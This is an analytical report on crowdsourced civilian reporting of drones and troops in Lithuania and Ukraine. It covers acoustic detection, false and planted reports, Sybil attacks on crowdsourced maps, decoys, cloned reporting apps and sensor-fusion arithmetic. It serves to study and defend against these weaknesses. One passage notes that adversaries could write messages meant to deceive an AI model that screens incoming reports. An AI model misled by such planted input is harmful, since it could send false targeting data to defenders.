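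The faster the engine is moving, the more its pitch drops as it passes. If sound travels at *c* and the engine at *v*, the pitch as the engine flies straight towards the phone is (*c* + *v*)/(*c* − *v*) times the pitch as it flies straight away. Sound travels at about 340 metres a second and a Shahed at about 50, so the ratio is 390/290, or 1.34. The pitch falls by about a quarter, which anyone with normal hearing would notice. For a lawnmower at walking pace, the fall is less than one percent. The filter also uses changes in throttle and other details to help separate a Shahed or a light aircraft from an airliner or a small hobby drone.

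A hand-built filter needs less computing power than a neural network, so the app can run on old phones. Zujus estimates that a phone can keep listening for six to eight hours without mains power, which would cover most of a night's blackout. The second algorithm also serves a security purpose because it stays on Mainline's server, so an adversary cannot download it and take it apart to learn how it works, as anyone can with the filter in the app.

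Some mistakes get past the filter. Music that resembles dubstep, an electronic genre with deep, wobbling bass, has been a particular problem, and Mainline has been training a neural network on the server to deal with such errors. At the end of the chain, a person listens to the clips to keep unverified sounds off the map. This check takes time, and a Shahed travels three kilometres for every minute that a clip waits.

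### How many phones would be enough?

Zujus says that a thousand sensors in a country, perhaps one every 20 kilometres, would give an impression of where a drone had flown. Following its route in real time would take three sensors for every five square kilometres. Lithuania covers about 65,000 square kilometres, so it would need some 39,000 phones at that density.

Mainline's goal of 10,000 participants is about a quarter of that number. If they all lived near Belarus, they could cover a strip about 25 kilometres deep along the whole border. A Shahed would cross that strip in a little over eight minutes. But volunteers will not all live near the border or be evenly spaced, and few people live in parts of the region, so a drone that flies over forest and lakes may pass no phones at all.

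The network is also still far from its goal. According to Lynes, 1,300 people signed up on the day the Android app came out, many of them from Lithuanian civil preparedness organisations. In mid-September, the reported total was still "more than 1,000". Either few people joined over the summer or the two figures count different things, such as people who registered and people who left a phone running.

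Mainline has been adding sensors that do not depend on volunteers. In June it was discussing putting sensors on mobile operators' towers, and it also planned to use sound from residents' surveillance cameras.

### September and November 2026

A sensor on a tower belonging to the company Baltic Towers detected a drone on the night of 15 September, 15min reported. A fighter jet later shot the drone down, according to Diena.lt's *Kviečia jungtis prie dronų aptikimo platformos*. The detection showed that Mainline's acoustic method could pick up a real intruder, but it was a poor test of the phones.

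NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down the drone that residents' phones detected on the night of 11 November, according to Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026). The difficulty that night was evidently hitting the drone, so a better detection network might not have helped.

Euronews also reported four drones and dozens of suspected weather balloons moving from Belarus towards NATO's border. Jačauskas, in *Dronų radarai, kuriuos gali įsidiegti kiekvienas*, reports two drones, only one of which entered Lithuania. The figures may cover different areas or stages of the night. A listening network could be useful on such a night because balloons have no engines. If radar shows an object and the phones beneath it pick up engine noise, the object is probably not a balloon.

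Sound is weaker evidence of whose drone it is. Jačauskas reports that the two drones were presumably Ukrainian and had strayed on their way to Russia. When the other drone exploded in the lake, many people thought it was a Shahed because it sounded like a lawnmower, but the authorities then said that it too was Ukrainian. Drone Radar can help establish that a drone is there, but someone else has to find out who sent it.

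The Lithuanian military has been acquiring acoustic sensors of its own. European Pravda's *Lithuania to deploy Ukrainian acoustic drone detection system in 2026* (2025) reports that its commander, Raimundas Vaikšnoras, said in July 2025 that the military had set aside money for a Ukrainian system, would test it by the end of the year and would start using it in 2026. In Ukraine, such sensors send data to mobile fire teams, which carry tablets and anti-aircraft guns and need little training to respond, according to NATO's *UAS acoustic sensor systems for artillery and drone threat detection* (2026). Drone Radar relies on the same physics, but in Mainline's published account its detections end up as marks on a public map rather than with gun crews.

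### What varies most

The table compares these systems with ePPO.

| System | Who runs it | What participants are told | What they supply | Use of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ePPO (Ukraine) | Private developers, for the armed forces | Reports help to shoot down drones and missiles | A tap, a location and a direction | Targeting and warning |
| Radar (Russia) | A political movement, which forwards reports to officials | Reports help to destroy enemy weapons, and knowingly false ones are a crime | Sightings of drones, missiles and suspected saboteurs | Presumably targeting |
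| Sentry (Syria) | Private developers | Reports warn civilians of air strikes | Aircraft type, activity and direction | Warning |
| Premise Data (43 countries) | A company with business and government clients | The task and the pay, but not necessarily the client | Photographs, survey answers and prices | Commercial and government research, with military uses proposed |
| Drone Radar (Lithuania) | A start-up with civic partners | The phone will listen for drones | Ten-second sound clips | A public map |

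The systems differ most in what participants know about who uses their reports and why. Radar's promoters tell people that their reports will help to destroy weapons, while Premise designed some tasks so that contributors might never learn of a government client. Who runs a system is a poor guide to what participants are told. Private developers built ePPO, Sentry, Drone Radar and the Premise app, but they gave participants very different accounts of what the data was for.

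The organisers also had different ways of deciding whom to believe. Ukraine could use Diia, a trusted state identity app that was already on most smartphones. Sentry's developers could not use a state login, because the Syrian government was carrying out many of the air strikes and no sensible observer would have logged in through one of its services. They could compare sightings with microphones and open-source media instead. Russia's People's Front adds the threat of prosecution, and Mainline relies on two algorithms and a human listener. A state login matters most when nobody has time to check a report before it reaches the gunners, as with ePPO.

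*Citizen Sensors* proposes that special operations forces give reporting apps to communities threatened by drug cartels, and notes that Mexico has 1.16 mobile subscriptions per person and Colombia 1.74. These figures overstate the number of smartphones because they count subscriptions of every kind, but they suggest that many people could take part. It is less certain that they would trust the app. Where a cartel has bribed officials, a government login could give the cartel a list of the people reporting on it. The essay suggests having an outside company verify users so that the app records only that someone has passed the check, but the company would still have their names.

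Diia cannot fully explain ePPO's size. The Ukrainian app has 850,000 verified users, nearly 3 percent of the roughly 30 million people in government-controlled territory. Drone Radar's thousand or so participants are about 0.04 percent of Lithuania's population. Ukrainians have had years of drone and missile attacks as a reason to install ePPO, and they receive warnings in return. Lithuanians have seen a handful of stray drones, and joining the original Android scheme also required a spare phone and somewhere to leave it plugged in.

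## How can false and planted reports be detected?

An honest civilian report can still mislead. Someone may mistake a helicopter for a drone, or correctly report a tank that has since driven away. Spoofing means deliberately feeding a reporting system false reports or false identities. The table sorts the main failures by who sends the report and what is wrong with it.

| Failure | Who sends the report | What is wrong |
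|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | An honest user | The object is something else |
| Stale or repeated report | An honest user | The object has moved, or the system counts it twice |
| Deliberate lie | A real user | There is no such object |
| False crowd | One attacker posing as many users | Agreement between reports means nothing |
| Stolen account | An attacker using a real person's name | The sender is not who the system thinks |
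| Decoy | An honest user | The object is there, but the enemy built it to mislead |
| Imitation app | An honest user | The report goes to the enemy |

Verifying users' identities helps mainly against one person posing as many. It does not prevent mistakes by honest users, who may well account for most wrong reports. No one appears to have published a count of false reports in eVorog or ePPO, so the useful numbers come from elsewhere.

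### Honest mistakes in New Jersey

In November 2024, people in New Jersey began reporting mysterious drones at night, and reports from other states soon followed. The FBI received more than 5,000 tips within a few weeks, which yielded about 100 leads, according to Murray (2024) of ABC News. Federal agencies concluded that the sightings were not "anything anomalous" and posed no threat to national security or public safety. In a joint statement quoted in FOX 5 DC's *Drone sightings*, the agencies said that people had seen lawful commercial, hobby and police drones, and had mistaken aeroplanes, helicopters and stars for drones.

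About 2 percent of the tips gave investigators something to follow up. Some of the rest came from people who had correctly identified a drone but wrongly thought it was suspicious. The United States has more than a million registered drones, and an observer on the ground usually can't tell who is flying one.

The investigators also had days to work on the question, while an air-defence crew may have four minutes. On 12 December, the US Department of Homeland Security and the FBI said jointly that they were still trying to confirm whether the reported objects were drones (DHS, 2024). They gave a fuller answer four days later.

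Ukraine's error rate is probably much lower. The country closed its airspace to civil flights in February 2022, so there are no airliners to confuse with drones, and many Ukrainians have heard Shaheds often enough to recognize the engine. Real attacks are also frequent, so a person who reports a drone is more likely to be right. But Ukraine also flies its own helicopters and drones. *Citizen Sensors* notes that observers may report friendly forces as enemies, and recommends filtering out such reports. That works only if the system has the locations of friendly forces, which their commanders may not want to share.

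### One attacker, many users

A system that trusts a sighting because many people report it is vulnerable to a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many. The best-known demonstration on a crowdsourced map is *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2015), which tested Waze, a navigation app that estimates traffic from its users' phones.

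Researchers chose a remote Texas highway in the middle of the night, checked that no real users were nearby, and used a single server with 2 gigabytes of memory to simulate 1,000 cars driving along it at 15 miles an hour. Waze showed a traffic jam after five minutes and kept showing it for the rest of the hour-long test. On an empty road, one simulated car was enough to make Waze show a jam.

Real drivers made the deception harder, but less than one might expect. The researchers varied the mix of slow and fast simulated cars and inferred that Waze gave extra weight to the larger group. Suppose three false cars report 10 miles an hour and two honest ones report 30. The plain average is 18, but the inferred formula gives 13.2. Giving the majority extra weight is a sensible way to suppress a few faulty readings, but it also helps an attacker who can outnumber the honest users.

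In another test, two "not there" votes in a row removed a reported event from the map. A targeting system with the same feature would let fake users erase true sightings. This could be worse than adding false ones, which waste a crew's attention, because the crew may not notice a real missile if its mark is gone.

This matters most in the villages, whose signals gunners particularly value, because a false signal there would have few honest ones to contradict it.

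Wang and colleagues proposed detecting simulated phones by recording which phones have been near each other. When two users pass on the road, one phone broadcasts a random code over Wi-Fi and the other sends the code back to the server. In highway tests, this worked 98 percent of the time when the cars were within 80 metres of each other, and less than 10 percent beyond 140 metres. Over months, these encounters form a network of links between phones. Simulated phones can link only to each other and to the attacker's own handsets, so even a thousand of them have few links to everybody else's phones. Software can search for such isolated clusters.

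In a system like ePPO, the method would be biased against people in remote villages. They meet few other users, so their phones would look more like fakes than a Kyiv commuter's would. In occupied territory, a record of which phones had been near each other would also be very useful to Russian investigators.

Researchers are still working on how to detect false reports. Khan, Utsho and Jahan (2026) write in *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* that existing detectors raise many false alarms because genuine and false vehicles follow overlapping tracks. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) proposes looking for departures from normal traffic. A normal mass drone attack is much harder to define than normal road traffic, especially when the attacker keeps changing the routes.

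Russia has access to fake accounts on the scale needed to plant reports. The SSU says it detained a man in Dnipro who had used Ukrainian SIM cards to register almost 15,000 fake accounts on social networks and messengers, and that his main customers were Russian intelligence services. DFRLab's *Digital occupation* (2025) analysed 3,634 automated accounts that posted pro-Russian comments in Telegram channels popular in occupied areas. These accounts spread propaganda, but neither case shows anyone using them to send false sightings.

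### What a Diia login can establish

A Diia login makes it much harder to fake a crowd of users, because each fake user needs a real citizen's identity. In Media Center Ukraine's *ePPO app has been in operation for a year* (2023), Suldin, the app's developer, makes the same case for its login as Fedorov does for eVorog's. Fedorov went further and said that the login ensured high-quality, verified submissions, as Rubryka reported. But Diia verifies only the sender's identity, so it cannot confirm that a reported tank is there.

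Criminals have also got into other people's Diia profiles. In October 2025, Ukrainian police described a group that used stolen passwords to enter victims' banking apps, then reached their Diia profiles through BankID, which lets bank customers prove their identity online. The group opened accounts in the names of at least 286 people and borrowed more than 4 million hryvnias, according to dev.ua's *Police expose group that applied for loans using deepfakes*. UNN's *Fraudsters used artificial intelligence to take out loans for Ukrainians* adds that the organiser passed the banks' automatic photo checks with AI-made videos that put the victims' faces over her own.

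The group wanted money, and the police did not accuse it of sending false sightings. It is unclear whether the access it gained would have been enough to register with ePPO. But Suldin counted 530 alerts in an entire mass attack in 2023, so 286 stolen accounts sending one alert each could have increased that total by more than half. The accounts would be most dangerous if they all appeared to be in one thinly populated district.

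Attackers can also steal the account through which someone sends a report. eVorog runs on Telegram, and the SSU and the FBI have accused Russian intelligence services of systematically hacking the messaging accounts of officials, soldiers and activists. Under occupation, seizing an unlocked phone is simpler than hacking an account. A soldier who does this may be able to send a report under the owner's verified name, unless the chatbot requires a new login each time.

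Real citizens can also send false reports. Rubryka reports that Ukrainian authorities detained more than 450 people in 2024 over arson attacks on behalf of Russian operatives. Many of those detained presumably wanted quick money. Someone willing to burn a vehicle for pay might also send a false sighting, which takes less effort and feels less like a crime.

Penalties like the one Russia's Radar app threatens are meant to deter false reports, and a verified login makes it easier to find the people who send them. Article 259 of Ukraine's criminal code punishes knowingly false warnings of explosions, arson and similar dangers, but it is aimed at bomb hoaxes and may not cover a report of an invented drone. The arson cases suggest that the prospect of prison doesn't deter everyone. Prosecution also comes too late to save an interceptor already fired, and Ukrainian police can't reach someone in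 Moscow or occupied Melitopol, so penalties are probably most useful against bored pranksters.

### Location, time and pictures

Automatic location and time stamps can expose some lies, such as a report about Kherson sent from a phone in Lviv. However, the stamps are only as reliable as the data the phone receives. Wang and colleagues could place simulated phones anywhere on the map because Waze could not reliably authenticate locations.

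In Ukraine, an honest user's phone can also give the wrong location and time. Ukrainian forces counter drones by broadcasting false satellite signals (GPS spoofing). The Record's *Ukrainian military’s anti-drone GPS spoofing spills into civilians’ phones* reports that in autumn 2024 phones in Kyiv behaved as if they were in Moscow, Bryansk, Kursk or Belgorod and switched to Russian time, so people missed appointments. The armed forces' General Staff confirmed the side effect in Ukrinform's *General Staff explains GPS confusion in Ukraine* and said that it occurs during air-raid alerts, which is when ePPO's users are most likely to report.

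A mark that jumps to Moscow is easy to reject, though rejecting it loses a true report in the middle of an attack. A smaller error could do more harm. If the phone's reported position is off by 10 kilometres, the mark puts a Shahed more than three minutes' flight from its true position. The system could compare the satellite position with the phone towers in range, which do not depend on GPS. It could also time a report by when it reaches the server, but that would not work for an app such as Bachu, whose reports may wait on a phone for hours until a connection returns.

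eVorog also receives photographs and video, which give an analyst more to check. A search for matching images can find an old photograph that someone has sent again. The analyst can compare buildings, road markings and trees with satellite images, and use the shadows to estimate the time of day. These checks work well against recycled pictures and careless lies. They work less well against a picture that somebody has altered with AI, because a real photograph of a street with a false tank in it keeps every landmark that the analyst would look up.

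Software that looks for traces of AI generation can help, but it has to be updated as the programs that make the pictures improve. In the loan fraud, automatic checks at Ukrainian banks accepted the false videos, even though banks have a strong financial reason to catch them.

Another approach is to establish provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from and what was done to it. Some cameras and phones can attach a cryptographic signature when they take a picture, which makes later changes to the file detectable. A valid signature shows that a particular device recorded the image, but someone could still have photographed a screen or an inflatable tank. If the signature identifies the phone, it could also help Russia find the person who took the picture.

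ePPO avoids the problem of false pictures by not asking for any, which also leaves analysts with almost nothing to check.

### Grading the source

Intelligence services grade information they cannot check at once. In the Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence developed and NATO countries still use, an analyst gives each report a letter and a number. The letter rates the source's reliability, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for a source the analyst cannot judge. The number rates the information itself, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), with 6 for information whose truth the analyst cannot judge.

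The analyst is supposed to rate the source's reliability and the information's credibility separately. A trusted informant may repeat a rumour, which might get a B5. If a satellite image confirms a stranger's report, the rating is F1. A first-time eVorog user should get an F however securely Diia has verified them, because knowing somebody's name is little evidence of how well they recognise an armoured vehicle.

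A user's grade could improve as more of their reports are checked. One eVorog user had sent 347 reports by late 2024, which is plenty for a track record if somebody checked enough of them. ePPO's users average about five reports each, which is too few to reliably distinguish a user who is right 90 percent of the time from one who is right 80 percent of the time, even if all five reports are correct. The first user has a 59 percent chance of getting all five right, and the second has a 33 percent chance.

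A patient adversary can also earn a good grade. Double agents have traditionally supplied true but harmless information for months before telling an important lie, and a false eVorog user could do the same by reporting equipment that Russia was about to move anyway. Neither Fedorov nor Ilya Vitiuk, who described the Security Service's process, mentions grading individual users.

### Looking for a second source

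The most direct way to detect a false report is to check each report against an independent source. The Security Service's drone and satellite checks are an example. If officers made these checks every time, an invented convoy would waste a drone flight but would not lead to a strike. The checks also catch outdated reports, because the drone shows what is there now.

Checking a report by drone takes time. A reconnaissance drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs 12 minutes to reach a village 20 kilometres away, and by then a column moving at 30 kilometres an hour has gone another six. The number of drones is also limited. An attacker who sends hundreds of plausible false reports can do harm even if each is quickly disproved, because a drone sent to check a false report can't check on a real convoy at the same time. This is the main weakness of an anonymous chatbot, and a verified login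 helps by limiting the number of senders.

Nobody can send a drone to look at a cruise missile in flight, so ePPO has to check reports against radar, acoustic sensors and other users' reports. Other users' reports corroborate the first only if those users noticed the object for themselves. Ten people who read the same Telegram post and then go outside may all mistake the same lorry for a Shahed. The public drone map that opened in October 2026 could make this worse, because it shows people which direction to expect a drone from. If some of them then report what the map led them to expect, their reports could seem to confirm the map.

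*Citizen Sensors* recommends that software look for outliers, much as banks look for unusual payments and maritime analysts look for ships that seem to move faster than their type can. For example, a track that requires a Shahed to fly at 900 kilometres an hour is obviously wrong. According to the essay, this should work better with more observers, since each error then matters less. But the first correct report of a missile on an unexpected route is also an outlier, so a filter strict enough to remove every odd report would remove some of the most valuable ones. Giving odd reports less weight therefore makes more sense than deleting them.

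Screening reports with AI can introduce new weaknesses. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that putting commercial AI models into military intelligence systems gives adversaries more ways to attack those systems. If such a model sorted incoming messages, an adversary might write messages to deceive the model rather than the officer who reads its summary. They discuss military systems in general and give no example from a civilian reporting app.

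### Decoys and the dispute over Delta

Decoys get past all these checks, because the witness is honest and the object is really there. According to an Associated Press investigation that Ukrinform summarised, Russia devised a plan in late 2022, codenamed Operation False Target, to launch armed drones together with dozens of decoys, some stuffed with rags or foam. The decoys look the same as armed drones on radar. The radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov told the AP in 2024 that decoys made up more than half of the drones sent against Ukraine. An analyst in Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026) estimated the share at 30 to 40 percent for May 2026. That would be 2,100 to 2,800 decoys among the roughly 7,000 launches expected that month.

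A person who reports a decoy drone has done nothing wrong, and a second witness or a radar will confirm the report. The crew must then decide whether to shoot based on how many interceptors it has left. Ignoring decoys is also risky, since some carry cameras or other equipment that helps guide the armed drones and locate Ukrainian radars. On the ground, a dummy tank can deceive both the resident who photographs it and the crew of the drone sent to check.

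In September 2025, a claim circulated that Russia had manipulated what users could see on Delta, the Ukrainian military's shared map. Euromaidan Press' *Moscow blinds “eyes” of Ukraine’s partners with phantom advances* reported that President Volodymyr Zelensky had explained how Russia manipulates information from the system. This sounds as if Russia tampered with the map or planted reports in it.

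At a briefing on 27 September, quoted in Interfax-Ukraine's *Delta system only tracks enemy in specific settlements* (2025), Zelensky said that Delta records where Russian soldiers have entered a place, but not that they are a small sabotage group or that Ukrainian troops will soon destroy them. In his example, three to five soldiers enter a village and are dead by evening, but by then someone in Washington has shown President Trump a map on which the village appears occupied.

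He described accurate marks that go out of date and that readers take to mean more than they do. He did not mention hacking, false data or civilian reports, so the episode is not evidence that anyone deceived Delta with false civilian reports. Russia can still exploit such misreadings, as Euromaidan Press says its propaganda does, and could even send small groups forward partly to create marks. Dating each mark and clearly distinguishing "seen here" from "controls this place" would do more to prevent these misreadings than an identity check.

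Zelensky also had a political reason to play down how much territory Russia held. His account of what the marks mean can be right even if Russia had taken some of the villages.

### Imitation apps

A fake reporting service deceives the person making the report and may never interact with the real system. The Poltava Regional Military Administration (2025) reported that eVorog had six clones on Telegram by March 2025, some of them inactive. Detector Media's *Eight fake chats copying the official “Main Intelligence Bot”* describes eight copies of the Ukrainian military intelligence agency's chatbot, aimed especially at people under occupation. The SSU has also warned of clones of its chatbot for reporting Russian recruiters.

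Someone who sends a sighting to a clone may give the enemy their name, their location and proof that they tried to inform the army. They may also wrongly believe that the army received their report.

The largest well-documented case involved a map of Ukrainian recruiters, not Russian troops. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Hybrid Russian Espionage and Influence Campaign Aims to Compromise Ukrainian Military Recruits* (2024) describes a suspected Russian operation that used a Telegram persona named "Civil Defense" to offer free software that supposedly let potential conscripts see and share military recruiters' locations. The download delivered a program that steals passwords and other data to Windows computers, and on Android phones it installed a backdoor that could monitor location, sound and typing.

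On 18 September 2024, a genuine missile-alert channel with more than 80,000 subscribers promoted the service, probably because the service's operators had paid for the post. Google does not say how many people installed the software. The website told Android users that it distributed the app outside the official store to protect their "anonymity and security", and its videos showed them how to turn off the phone's malware protection. Ukraine later blocked the site.

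The map was a decoy, although users could register and add markers. Google found that the same user had added every marker on the same day. Markers from a real crowd would have had different names and dates. Anyone with access to these records could have spotted the fraud immediately, but people looking at the map saw only the markers.

The official defence against cloned chatbots is Botchecker, a database where people can look up a chatbot before they use it. About 100,000 people used it in its first three years, according to *The enemy is cloning government chatbots*, a notice from Chuguiv gromada, a municipality in the Kharkiv region. The database helps people who are already suspicious. Opening eVorog from inside Diia, as the digital ministry advises, avoids the search, but criminals imitate Diia too. Melnychenko's *Fraudsters have created a fake version of ‘Diy’* describes a copy of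 Diia's BankID page that prompted visitors to install a malicious app.

### Names and safety under occupation

The more the state knows about a reporter, the more Russia can learn if it captures the reporter's phone or breaks into the database. In most of government-controlled Ukraine the risk is modest, and it is reasonable to require a Diia login when marks reach gunners within seconds. In occupied areas, the same login can put a reporter in serious danger.

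Even weak signs of loyalty to Ukraine attract attention in the occupied territories. In Crimea, a Ukrainian keyboard on a child's phone can lead to further checks on the family, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian-installed authorities check students' phones in occupied Crimea*. A Ukrainian government app would presumably be harder to explain. Communication is also becoming more difficult. RSF's *In Ukraine's occupied territories, the Kremlin's messaging app Max* describes the spread of Max, which requires a Russian or Belarusian phone number, collects users' data and blocks contact with the rest of Ukraine.

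Fedorov advises reporters to delete their pictures and conversations afterwards, but an emptied phone can also arouse suspicion. Meduza's *Russia has denied entry to multiple Ukrainians for deleting content* (2025) describes a man who had reportedly erased 5,000 photos and videos, and a woman whom border officials stopped in Moscow after she had wiped her chats and photo gallery. Her phone also contained contacts linked to the Security Service and the Ukrainian armed forces, which counted against her too. Both were trying to enter Russia, and soldiers at a checkpoint in an occupied town may look for different things. Still, deleting one picture among thousands is probably safer than emptying the phone.

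*Citizen Sensors* suggests accepting unverified reports when the best-placed observers can't safely identify themselves, if analysts can check the reports another way. Cryptography offers a compromise in which a trusted body checks each person's identity once and issues a digital token that proves the holder is a verified citizen without revealing which one. This would still block false crowds, because each citizen would get only one token. The state would lose the ability to trace a liar, and a soldier could still find the token or the app on the phone.

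How much a system needs to know about its users depends largely on how much time there is to check their reports. By this reasoning, the Security Service's chatbot can accept anonymous reports, but ePPO has to identify its users because there is little time to check what they send. eVorog's requirement for a verified name is harder to justify this way, since staff have time to examine its reports and many of its users live under occupation. The requirement may exist because eVorog also collects evidence of war crimes, and a prosecutor will find a photograph much easier to use in court if a known witness can say when and where they took it.

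## How does software combine many reports into one picture?

When ten people report the same drone, data fusion should give the gunners one mark in the right place. The best-known model of fusion comes from the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a US defence research group. *Data Sensor Fusion In Digital Twin Technology For Enhanced Capabilities* (2025) notes that the model allows human input alongside sensors and databases.

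With civilian reports, fusion has five stages:

1. Software turns each message, picture or button press into an entry with standard fields, such as time, place, type of object and source.
2. It decides which entries concern the same object.
3. It estimates where the object is and where it is heading.
4. It attaches a confidence to the estimate.
5. It sends the result to a map or to a person.

Early mistakes carry through to later stages. If the software puts a tank in the wrong village at the first stage, later stages can calculate its position very precisely and still be wrong.

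### Turning reports into entries

A press of ePPO's red button needs almost no interpretation, while a photograph needs an analyst or image-recognition software. Written text is harder to interpret. For example, the message "Two tanks behind the old dairy, one left for the bridge an hour ago" contains two places and two times, and only somebody local knows where the dairy was. Place names can also be ambiguous, since Ukraine has dozens of villages called Ivanivka.

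Language models can now do much of this work. *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response* (Cafferata, Demarco and colleagues, 2026) tested several on 467 English-language aid documents. The models had to mark real locations and ignore phrases such as "the Ambassador of Argentina". GPT-5 found 99 percent of the locations at least in part, but 13 percent of what it marked was wrong. This is a reasonable tradeoff for aid workers, since a reviewer can delete a false location but may never notice a missing one.

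Putting the names on a map was harder. A language-model agent looked up each name in GeoNames, a public database of places, and chose exactly the right entry for 79 percent of the locations, compared with 59 percent for an older rule-based program. Some of the older program's mistakes were absurd, such as placing the "central Mediterranean" at Davao in the Philippines. A tired analyst might miss the agent's more plausible errors, such as taking "eastern South Sudan" to mean the state of Eastern Equatoria.

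The agent placed 82 percent of the locations within 161 kilometres of their true position. That may be accurate enough for planning aid, but not for aiming artillery. These percentages are only a rough guide, because stronger models have come out since the test and a hurried message in Ukrainian is very different from an aid document in English. eVorog avoids part of the problem by recording the phone's coordinates, but these show where the witness is standing, and the tank may be a kilometre away.

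Ukrainian developers have tried similar tools on other material. Khomenko's *Ukraine Develops AI to Track Russian Troops Through Social Media* describes a system that the defence innovation centre Boryviter was testing in 2025. It processed about 1,000 posts a day from Russian military bloggers and other public sources, filtered them by keyword and turned the useful ones into structured observations. It could not yet detect whether an observation was already known. Software with this gap may treat a copied post as new information.

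Language models can also summarise. *SMARTBOOK* (Reddy, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used them to draft situation reports from news about the war in Ukraine, with each claim linked to its source. The drafts were a useful start. An expert analyst who edited them removed less than 2.5 percent of the text, but spent most of the effort adding evidence.

### Deciding which entries concern the same object

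Suppose the software last located a Shahed drone two minutes ago. At 180 kilometres an hour, the drone has flown six kilometres, so a new report from 15 kilometres away must be about something else or be wrong. For reports from within six kilometres, the software can check whether the type matches and whether the reported direction passes close to where the drone should now be.

Two drones flying close together are hard to tell apart because a report may fit either track. The simplest method immediately assigns each report to the track it fits best and never changes the assignment. A wrong assignment shifts the track away from the drone's actual path, which makes another wrong assignment more likely.

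In *Robust Report Level Cluster-to-Track Fusion*, Schubert of the Swedish Defence Research Agency proposed that each track keep a group of recent reports that the software can still move to another track. When a new report joins the group, the oldest one leaves it and becomes a fixed part of the track. Schubert found that this method matched reports to tracks better than assigning them one at a time, and ran faster than sorting all of them again. The drawback for gunners is that the newest part of a track, which they care about most, can still change.

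### Estimating position and course

The following example is illustrative. Two observers stand three kilometres apart on an east-west line. The western one reports a drone on a bearing of 45 degrees (north-east), and the eastern one reports it on a bearing of 315 degrees (north-west). If the two lines of sight lean *α* and *β* degrees away from north towards each other, the drone's distance north of the observers' line is

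3 km / (tan *α* + tan *β*).

Both angles here are 45 degrees, whose tangent is 1, so the drone is 1.5 kilometres north of the midpoint between the observers and about 2.1 kilometres from each.

If the western observer's compass is off by 10 degrees, the crossing point moves by about 370 metres. If both observers' compasses are off by 10 degrees, it moves by between 450 and 640 metres, depending on the directions of the errors. Phone compasses can easily be this far off near a car or a steel balcony.

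The same error matters more when the drone is farther away. If the drone were five kilometres north of the midpoint, the lines of sight would be closer to parallel, and a 10-degree error in one of them would put the drone either 3.7 or 7.2 kilometres north, depending on the direction of the error. Observers who are farther apart give a better crossing angle, which is one reason to want users in many villages.

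A different error arises when ePPO's users report a drone that they have only heard. Sound takes just over six seconds to travel 2.1 kilometres, and in that time a Shahed flies about 310 metres. If both observers point at the noise, they are pointing at where the drone was when it made the sound. Their lines still cross, so nothing in the two reports shows that the mark is that far behind the drone. For a cruise missile at 800 kilometres an hour, the gap is almost 1.4 kilometres. Software can correct for the delay only if it has a record of whether each observer saw or heard the object.

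Errors in course matter most in a forecast. A Shahed covers 30 kilometres in ten minutes, so if the estimated course is off by 10 degrees, a ten-minute forecast would miss by about 5.2 kilometres and send the warning to the wrong village.

The software can easily get the course wrong by that much. If it estimates the course from two positions one minute apart, and each is off by 370 metres to opposite sides of the true path, the course is off by about 14 degrees. If the positions are three minutes apart, the same errors change the course by less than five degrees. But a drone may turn within three minutes, so the software can average two different courses into one that the drone never flew.

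Tracking software usually deals with this by updating its estimate with each report. One common method, the Kalman filter, predicts where the object should be, compares the prediction with the new report, and gives more weight to whichever is normally more accurate. If the prediction is typically off by one kilometre and the report by 500 metres, the report gets four times as much weight. If the two disagree by a kilometre, the estimate moves 800 metres from the prediction towards the report.

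### How confident should the software be?

The second example, also illustrative, concerns whether a drone is present at all. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a drone is over a village at a given moment. An observer has an 80 percent chance of reporting a drone if one is there, and a 5 percent chance of reporting one by mistake if none is.

A report is therefore 16 times as likely when a drone is present as when it is absent (80 divided by 5). Before any report, the odds are 1 to 99. One report changes them to 16 to 99, a probability of about 14 percent. That is much lower than most people would guess, because drones are so rare in this example that false reports outnumber true ones. A second independent report multiplies the odds by 16 again and brings the probability to 72 percent. A third brings it to 98 percent.

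The starting probability matters as much as the witnesses' reports. If radar has already shown a group of drones heading for the district, the chance that one is over the village might be 20 percent, and a single report would then raise it to 80 percent. Software can therefore reasonably act on fewer reports when other data show that an attack is under way.

The absence of a report is also evidence, at least in principle. If one of two such observers reports a drone and the other reports nothing, the probability that a drone is present is only about 3 percent. But that calculation assumes the second observer was awake, outdoors and ready to use the app. At three in the morning most ePPO users are asleep, so their silence is very weak evidence that no drone is present.

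### Three reports of one post

The jump from 14 to 98 percent depends on the three observers noticing the drone independently. Suppose one person posts a sighting on Telegram and three people who read it press the button without seeing anything. The software receives three reports based on one observation, so its estimate should stay near 14 percent. If it treats the reports as independent, it will put the probability at about 98 percent when there is probably no drone.

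Many cases fall between these extremes. Someone may read the post, go outside and hear a real engine, but be quicker than usual to call it a Shahed. One way to allow for this is to estimate how strongly the reports are correlated, from 0 for fully independent to 1 for pure copies. If *m* reports have a correlation of *ρ*, they count as roughly

*m* / (1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1))

independent ones. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, shows that this discount is exact under certain statistical assumptions. Yes-or-no sightings don't meet them, so here it is an approximation. With a correlation of 0.5, three reports count as one and a half, and the probability of a drone is about 39 percent. Adding more such reports helps less and less. Even a thousand of them count as fewer than two independent reports, so the probability never passes 72 percent.

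The practical difficulty is telling which reports share a source. Bara proves that the content of the reports is not always enough to settle this, because identical reports can come from separate observations and very different reports can come from the same observation. For example, two honest witnesses may both write "Shahed flying north", and somebody spreading a rumour may reword it.

Bara also tested this by calling a language model more than 20,000 times to read invented documents and report what they showed. When software treated the reports as independent, its stated range contained the true answer 94 percent of the time with one report, but only 26 percent of the time with 32 reports on the same document, because the range had become far too narrow. Reports on separate documents did not cause this problem. When a program tried to remove duplicates by comparing the text, its results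 changed a lot with the wording but hardly at all when the number of real sources rose fourfold.

ePPO has no text to compare. Its software could look for a burst of reports just after a popular channel posts a warning, or for users who nearly always report together. However, a real drone over a town also produces a burst of reports. A question in the app, such as "Did you see or hear it yourself?", would cost the user a second or two and give the software information it can't get from the button press.

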